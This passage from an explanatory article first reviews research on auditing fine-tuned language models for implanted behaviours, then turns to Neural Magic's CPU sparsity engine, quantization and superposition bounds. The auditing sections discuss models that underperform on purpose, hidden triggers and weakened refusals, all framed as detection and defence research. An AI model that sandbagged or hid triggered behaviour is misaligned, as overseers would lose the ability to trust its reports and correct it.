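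False alarms are a serious weakness. The adapter reported something like deliberate underperformance 33% of the time for two models that did underperform on purpose, and 15.8% of the time for AuditBench models that did not. A single such report is therefore only about twice as likely for a model that underperforms on purpose as for one that doesn't.

### Unplanned changes and the missing original

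In all these tests, the researchers chose the behavior and implanted it in the model. A company is more likely to damage a model by accident, for instance by weakening its refusals while teaching it to handle refunds. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned models that people had uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They gave 1,523 harmful requests to these models and their originals, measured how much more or less each fine-tuned model complied than its original, and trained adapters to report the difference.

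Yoshida and colleagues also tried to fix a flaw that Goel and colleagues had pointed out. DIT adds its adapter straight to the fine-tuned model without the original for comparison, so the combined model has no direct way to distinguish new behavior from old. The adapter may also disturb the change it should describe. The Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter (DAIA) instead takes two separate inputs at each layer: what the original weights produce and what fine-tuning adds. The first input still differs from what the original model would produce, because the numbers entering each layer already carry changes from the layers before it.

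The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method correctly identified whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither. The probe, like the one in Anthropic's jailbreak defense, uses the model's internal activations.

| Test | Model | Always giving the commonest answer | Probe | DIT-style adapter | DAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar subjects | Qwen3-14B | 64.6 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
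| New models, familiar subjects | Gemma3-12B | 53.7 | 50.9 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Familiar models, new subjects | Qwen3-14B | 43.7 | 64.8 | 62.1 | 66.9 |
| Familiar models, new subjects | Gemma3-12B | 45.0 | 64.7 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| New models, new subjects | Qwen3-14B | 48.4 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| New models, new subjects | Gemma3-12B | 51.0 | 47.1 | 43.6 | 51.9 |

When both the model and the subject were new, the DIT-style adapter did worse than always giving the same answer. DAIA beat that baseline clearly on one model and by less than a point on the other. Yoshida and colleagues concede that these scores alone show no clear practical advantage over probes, though a probe can't produce a written description of what changed. DAIA's written reports did better than the DIT-style adapter's in all six comparisons.

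### Weights or activations

Goel and colleagues don't know whether DIT reads a model's weights or only its *activations*, the numbers the model computes while processing an input. Fine-tuning changes both, and DIT always runs the model. One co-author wrote in a LessWrong reply that the adapter probably activates the hidden concept and then phrases it as an answer.

Shenoy and colleagues' results fit that guess. They replaced the adapter with one fixed list of numbers added to the activations at a single layer. The model then described its behavior correctly 2.4 times as often as with no help. The list is the same for every fine-tuned model, so it can't contain the answer. The model must already have had the information in an accessible form.

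*From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) compared running an adapter with treating its weights as data. Each adapter stored a document of instructions, and the goal was to reproduce that document. A DIT-like method that ran the adapter recovered 39–44% of the key instructions, while the best method that used only the weights recovered about 22%. One weights-only method did equally well when given the wrong adapter, so it had learned to write plausible instructions without using what the adapter stored.

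Running the adapter worked only when it had been trained on the document itself. When the adapter had learned from behavior alone, the method recovered 1–2%. DIT succeeded with behavioral adapters, but it had to name a topic rather than write a document, and it was trained on thousands of examples. With only 36 training examples, DIT's score falls to 2.32. Swadha and colleagues trained a version for behavioral adapters on 45 examples, and it recovered about 7%.

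Reading weights as data can work with enough examples. *LoRAcles* (2026) describes language models that take an adapter's compressed weights as input and answer questions about them. The developers fine-tuned up to 100,000 adapters on small sets of ordinary documents, rather than on invented behaviors, and asked about the documents. LoRAcles have the best reported results on AuditBench and are the first tool with some success at stating triggers that depend on meaning rather than an exact string. A control on one LoRAcle's model page suggests that it uses the weights. It predicted the right answers much better from a model's own weights than from another model's, and random numbers hurt its predictions less than the wrong weights did. LoRAcles' answers still include fabricated details and cover only the most prominent changes.

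### Comparing the two models

A company that has both the original and the fine-tuned model can also compare their activations. An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) ran the same harmless prompt through an original and a fine-tuned model and gave the oracle the difference between their activations. The oracle could often identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, although it had never been trained on a fine-tuned model. This method avoids the need to make thousands of examples. On AuditBench, however, activation oracles were among the tools that scored no higher than 44%. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a safety test in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic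 to check.

Simpler comparisons need no access to the model's internals. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe how two models' answers differ. This worked about as well as a method that looks for changes in the models' internal features. *Diff Mining* (2026) ranks the words that fine-tuning has made more likely. Such methods suit changes that show up in ordinary use, but they would probably fail on a well-hidden trigger, as Goel and colleagues' agent did.

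All these results may overstate how well the methods work, because narrow fine-tuning makes test models unusually easy to read, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports. Karvonen and colleagues made their tests harder by mixing ordinary conversations into their test models' training data, but Goel and colleagues trained their news models only on 100 versions of one story.

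Sheshadri and colleagues found that models are easier to audit when examiners implant a behavior by training them on documents about it rather than on demonstrations of it. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a LessWrong post, describes a method that keeps only the largest component of each weight change. The method succeeded on 85–98% of AuditBench's document-trained models and 18–38% of those trained on demonstrations. A company that downloads a model can't know which kind of training it had.

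## Running neural networks on ordinary processors

Most large neural networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once. GPUs are expensive, while every computer already has a central processing unit (CPU) to run ordinary programs. Shavit's company Neural Magic, which started in 2018, tried to make inference as fast on a CPU as on a GPU. Its 2020 brochure, *Deep Learning on CPUs*, promised high performance from "the CPUs you already own".

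The idea came from brain mapping. In an interview around 2022 with Yannic Kilcher, who makes machine learning videos, Shavit said that his laboratory had made an ordinary CPU match a GPU of the time in processing biological data.

### Pruning, skipping zeros and tensor columns

A GPU is fast because it does more arithmetic per second. Neural Magic's approach was to need less arithmetic, and it had three steps.

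The first is *pruning*, which means setting unimportant weights to zero. A common method removes the weights closest to zero, trains the network a little more so that the remaining weights can compensate, and repeats. Shavit compares pruning the connections between two layers to cutting cords with scissors until 5% or 10% are left. The share of weights that are zero is the network's *sparsity*. Customers could also download a model that Neural Magic had already pruned and fine-tune it on their own data.

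Pruning alone doesn't save time, because an ordinary program still multiplies by every zero. The second step is to use a sparse program, which skips the zeros. Suppose a neuron has the weights 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, −2 and 0. An ordinary program does eight multiplications, while a sparse one stores only the 3, the −2 and their positions, and does two. Shavit argues that GPUs gain little from this because their many small cores work in lockstep, so a core with nothing to do has to wait for the others. A CPU has fewer, more powerful cores that can work independently.

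Skipping the zeros removes 95% of the arithmetic, but the cores would then spend much of their time waiting for data, a problem the third step addresses. A CPU has a small, fast memory called a *cache* and a large, slow main memory. The waiting occurs because programs usually run a network one layer at a time, writing each layer's results to main memory and reading them back for the next.

Neural Magic therefore ran the network in depth-wise strips, called *tensor columns*. Suppose an image network has three layers, and each value depends on three neighboring rows of the layer before. To produce 10 rows of final output, the program needs 12 rows from the second layer, 14 from the first and 16 rows of the image. It can do all the computation for this strip in the cache and then start on the next, without sending the intermediate results to main memory.

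Neighboring strips need some of the same rows. Recomputing them would mean computing 36 rows for every 30 in this example, and more in a deeper network. Shavit told Kilcher that an algorithm for handling the overlaps was "the magic" of the method, but he didn't explain how it works.

### The argument for CPUs

In his talk slides *Tissue vs. Silicon*, Shavit estimates that the human cortex has 16 billion neurons, each firing about once every six seconds and connecting to about 700 others. Multiplying these gives about 2 trillion operations per second, less than his figure for an iPhone. But storing the cortex's 300 trillion connections at 4 bytes each would take 1.2 million gigabytes of memory, when a typical GPU had 16 to 32. He concludes that chip designers are building the opposite of a brain, with enormous computing power and very little memory.

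Shavit calls these calculations "back of the envelope", and the slides leave open whether a neuron connects to 700 others or 70. The larger weakness is that the brain's efficiency doesn't show that pruning today's networks will make them similarly efficient. He partly conceded this when he told Kilcher that nobody yet knew how to design very sparse networks, and that engineers should copy the brain's algorithm without copying its physical structure.

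Shavit also argued that CPUs can use far more memory than GPUs. Over three generations of GPUs, he said, computing power grew 15-fold but memory only 1.5-fold. A CPU can have terabytes of memory, so a model that would otherwise be split across 16 GPUs could fit on one machine. He expected this to matter more once models used only a few of their parts for each input. Many large models now do this, including Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion weights, but companies still run them mostly on GPUs. Shavit himself said that a CPU's main memory is slow.

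He also argued that software is easier to distribute if it needs no special chip. A company could ship it like any other program, to a data center, a phone or a security camera. Shavit accepted that firms like Google could afford to write the complicated software that moves data efficiently between CPUs and GPUs, but he doubted that a small company would want to. On small devices, pruning makes the model both faster and smaller. In Analytics India Magazine's *Future is sparse*, he said that algorithms offer far more room for improvement than hardware.

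Neural Magic described this aim as democratizing AI. In the *Sparsify* notice announcing the end of several products, the company wrote that "our mission was to democratize AI". Brian Stevens, by then chief executive, told TechBullion that he wanted to "democratize Generative AI for enterprises", and Red Hat used the word when it bought the company. Shavit made a similar argument about small firms but did not use the word in the Kilcher interview, the slides or his 2026 conversation with Alistarh.

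### Claimed and measured speeds

In the Kilcher interview, Shavit said that Neural Magic had pruned 95% of BERT-base, the smaller version of Google's 2018 language model BERT, and lost less than 1% in accuracy. He said a four-core CPU could then match the latency, or time to get one answer, of NVIDIA's A100, a leading GPU of the time. He added that the best way to use pruning was to start with a larger model, because a pruned BERT-large was faster and more accurate than an unpruned BERT-base.

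Matching an A100's latency is much easier than matching its throughput, the number of answers it produces per second, because a GPU can process many requests at once. Shavit acknowledged the A100's high throughput and hoped CPU makers would catch up by adding cores. He also seems to have compared a pruned model on the CPU with an unpruned one on the GPU, which would make it hard to tell how much of the gain came from the choice of processor.

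The pruning figure is consistent with the company's other statements. The abstract of its 2023 PyCon DE talk, *Why GPU Clusters Don't Need to Go Brrr?*, reports removing over 95% of the weights of models such as BERT and storing the rest in 8 bits each, while keeping over 99% of the original accuracy.

*Inducing and Exploiting Activation Sparsity for Fast Neural Network Inference* (Kurtz, Kopinsky and colleagues, 2020) gives more detailed measurements for a related technique, which looks for zeros in the activations instead of the weights. Shavit was a co-author, and nearly all the authors worked at Neural Magic. Many image networks use a function called ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero, so about half of their activations are zero without any pruning. The researchers raised that share by also setting small positive values to zero and retraining the network.

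Unlike pruned weights, these zeros appear in different places for each image, so the program has to find them while it runs. The table gives the time in milliseconds to process 64 images with three networks.

| Method | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA K80 GPU | 100 | 350 | 114 |
| CPU, standard software | 113 | 317 | 89 |
| CPU, Neural Magic, no zeros skipped | 107 | 256 | 63 |
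| CPU, Neural Magic, existing zeros skipped | 68 | 195 | 59 |
| CPU, Neural Magic, extra zeros added | 61 | 181 | 50 |

The CPU outperformed the K80 on all three networks, but the K80 was a weak baseline. It dated from 2014, and NVIDIA had since released several faster generations. Even the standard CPU software outperformed it on two of the networks.

The table also shows that Neural Magic ran ResNet50 about 137 milliseconds faster than the standard software. Better ordinary programming accounted for 61 milliseconds of the gain, skipping the existing zeros for another 61, and adding more zeros for only 14. Accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points. Kurtz and colleagues also found that each layer had a sharp limit, beyond which retraining could not restore the lost accuracy. These results support the claim that skipping zeros speeds up networks on a CPU, but they don't test the claims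 about BERT or the A100.

### The move to GPUs and the sale to Red Hat

When Shavit spoke to Kilcher, Neural Magic had not yet adapted its software to large language models. He called the CPU a natural place to run them because of its memory.

But these models are difficult for his method. When a conventional model generates text for a single user, the processor has to read nearly all of the model's weights for every token. Tensor columns keep intermediate results in the cache, but the weights are far too large to fit there. An A100 can read about 2,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, and a server CPU of the same period about 200. Even if arithmetic took no time, a model with 50 gigabytes of weights could generate at most 40 tokens per second on the GPU and 4 on the CPU. This probably helps explain why the company changed direction.

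A later Neural Magic product page lists separate GPU software alongside DeepSparse, the company's CPU engine. The GPU software was a version of vLLM, an open-source program from the University of California, Berkeley, that runs language models for many users at once. Red Hat announced on November 12, 2024, that it had agreed to buy Neural Magic, and its *FAQ* (2024) describes vLLM as the center of Neural Magic's business by then. Red Hat had completed the purchase by January 13, 2025, according to AIwire's *Red Hat Completes Acquisition of Neural Magic* (2025). On June 2, 2025, Neural Magic stopped developing DeepSparse and its pruning tools.

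Shavit's account of the hardware also changed. He had told Kilcher that CPUs were "naturally built" for irregular, brain-like computation, but the summary of his 2024 conference talk describes the memory systems of both CPUs and GPUs as poorly suited to the irregular patterns that sparsity creates.

The company's work on compression lasted longer than its CPU engine. One form of compression, *quantization*, stores each number with fewer bits. A 4-bit weight takes a quarter of the space of a 16-bit weight, but it can have only 16 possible values instead of 65,536. Alistarh's group developed a widely used quantization method, GPTQ, which goes through a trained model layer by layer and looks for compressed weights that give nearly the same outputs. Alistarh told Shavit in 2026 that he had once counted 55 million downloads of models compressed this way. The company was founded to make GPUs unnecessary,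 but its compression work made them cheaper to use because smaller weights reach a GPU's cores faster.

### Whether sparsity will return

In the 2026 conversation, Shavit asked whether quantization was reaching its limit. Alistarh answered that 4 bits was the practical frontier because current GPUs can't calculate directly with 2-bit numbers. Using fewer bits would still make a model easier to store and move. For a model with a trillion weights, the sizes are:

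| Bits per weight | Size |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2 terabytes |
| 4 | 500 gigabytes |
| 1 | 125 gigabytes |
| 0.8 | 100 gigabytes |

A model can use less than one bit per weight if the program compresses weights in blocks. Some blocks occur much more often than others, so the program can give them shorter codes, as Morse code does with common letters. Alistarh said that he and his former student Elias Frantar had reached about 0.8 bits per weight on trillion-weight models. A model that size would still take up about 100 gigabytes, which is too much for most laptops. Shavit thinks models need a thousandfold reduction, which would bring the size down from 16 bits per weight to 0.016, or 2 gigabytes in total.

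Alistarh expects sparsity to "make a comeback at least in the medium term". He argued that with so few bits per weight, zero is one of the few values available. If each weight must be −1, 0 or 1, many will be 0, and the program might as well skip them. When Shavit asked what share of its weights a model needs to keep, Alistarh guessed that 90% are "probably useless". Shavit replied that removing them could make models 10 times faster.

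The saving in storage would be smaller, because the file also has to record which weights are nonzero. Suppose 90% of a trillion weights are zero, in no particular pattern, and the rest are equally likely to be −1 or 1. The positions take at least 59 gigabytes and the signs another 12.5, for a total of about 71 gigabytes.

Shavit also asked about skipping zeros in the activations, the approach of the 2020 paper. Many current models have replaced ReLU with smoother functions that rarely produce an exact zero, and he wondered whether they could return to ReLU. Alistarh was less hopeful, saying that the idea comes up again about every two years, while successful models tend to rely on quantization.

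### A limit on compression

In theoretical work on superposition, Shavit and Adler study how many weights a network needs to compute a given number of features when it has fewer neurons than features. This bears on how far compression can go.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, each feature depends on two inputs. For example, a feature might be active only when a text is in French and mentions a dog. The network has to produce a list of such features in a given order, and the same design must work for any list, with only the weights changing. Two different lists therefore need two different sets of weights. Three features can appear in 6 orders, so the weights must contain at least 3 bits to distinguish them. For *m* features, the minimum is

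$$\log_2(m!) \approx m\log_2 m - 1.44\,m \text{ bits.}$$

A million features therefore require at least 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 megabytes. Adler and Shavit prove a similar bound for networks that get some inputs wrong. If the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed, a network with *n* neurons has on the order of *n*² weights and can compute at most on the order of *n*²/log *n* features. They also designed a network that comes close to this limit. The number of features a network can record as present, without computing them, grows exponentially with *n*.

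Adler and Shavit conclude that pruning, quantization and other kinds of compression can shrink a model only so far before it loses abilities. Under the formula, a 2-gigabyte model could compute at most roughly 580 million features of this kind. They estimate that large models use at least hundreds of millions of features and probably many more, so shrinking them a thousandfold might be impossible.

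That conclusion depends on whether the theorem applies to real models. In their September survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the bound covers a design that must be able to compute every list. A network that computes one particular list may need far fewer weights. They cite a design that computes every possible pair of inputs at once, in a fixed order. Its width grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs, whereas the bound would require it to grow at least in proportion to that number. A trained language model also computes one fixed set of features, so anyone applying the bound to pruning would first have to show that the model meets the bound's assumptions.

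### Reading a formula from the weights

Adler and Shavit's design gives each feature a code, which is a set of neurons that combine the feature's two inputs. With Alistarh, they then tested whether ordinary training produces such codes. In one experiment from *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, they divided 16 inputs into eight pairs and trained a network with 16 hidden neurons to answer "true" if both inputs in at least one pair were on.

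The trained weights looked random until the researchers placed paired inputs side by side and separated the neurons that push the answer toward "true" from those that push it toward "false". Among the "true" neurons, inputs 3 and 11, which formed a pair, had positive weights on the same six, while the unpaired inputs 3 and 4 shared only two. Each neuron served several pairs, so looking at one neuron would not have revealed the formula.

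A simple program could recover the pairs from the first layer's weights alone. It ignored the weights' signs and matched each input with the one whose weights were most similar. When the network was trained on enough examples to learn its task well, the program almost always recovered the whole formula. Unlike DIT, it did not run the model or need thousands of fine-tuned examples. But it relied on knowing that the formula consists of pairs, and a language model's weights come with no such description.

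The researchers also made the task harder, using groups of four inputs and hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Errors began when the number of groups reached the number of neurons. The researchers attribute these errors to codes that overlap too much, and found no sign that the network had another method to use instead. Shi and colleagues accept the experiments as evidence that training can produce such codes in small networks, but consider it unresolved which tasks and training methods produce them. The networks began to fail well before the number of features approached *n*²/log *n*. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but training may find much less efficient codes than the theory allows.
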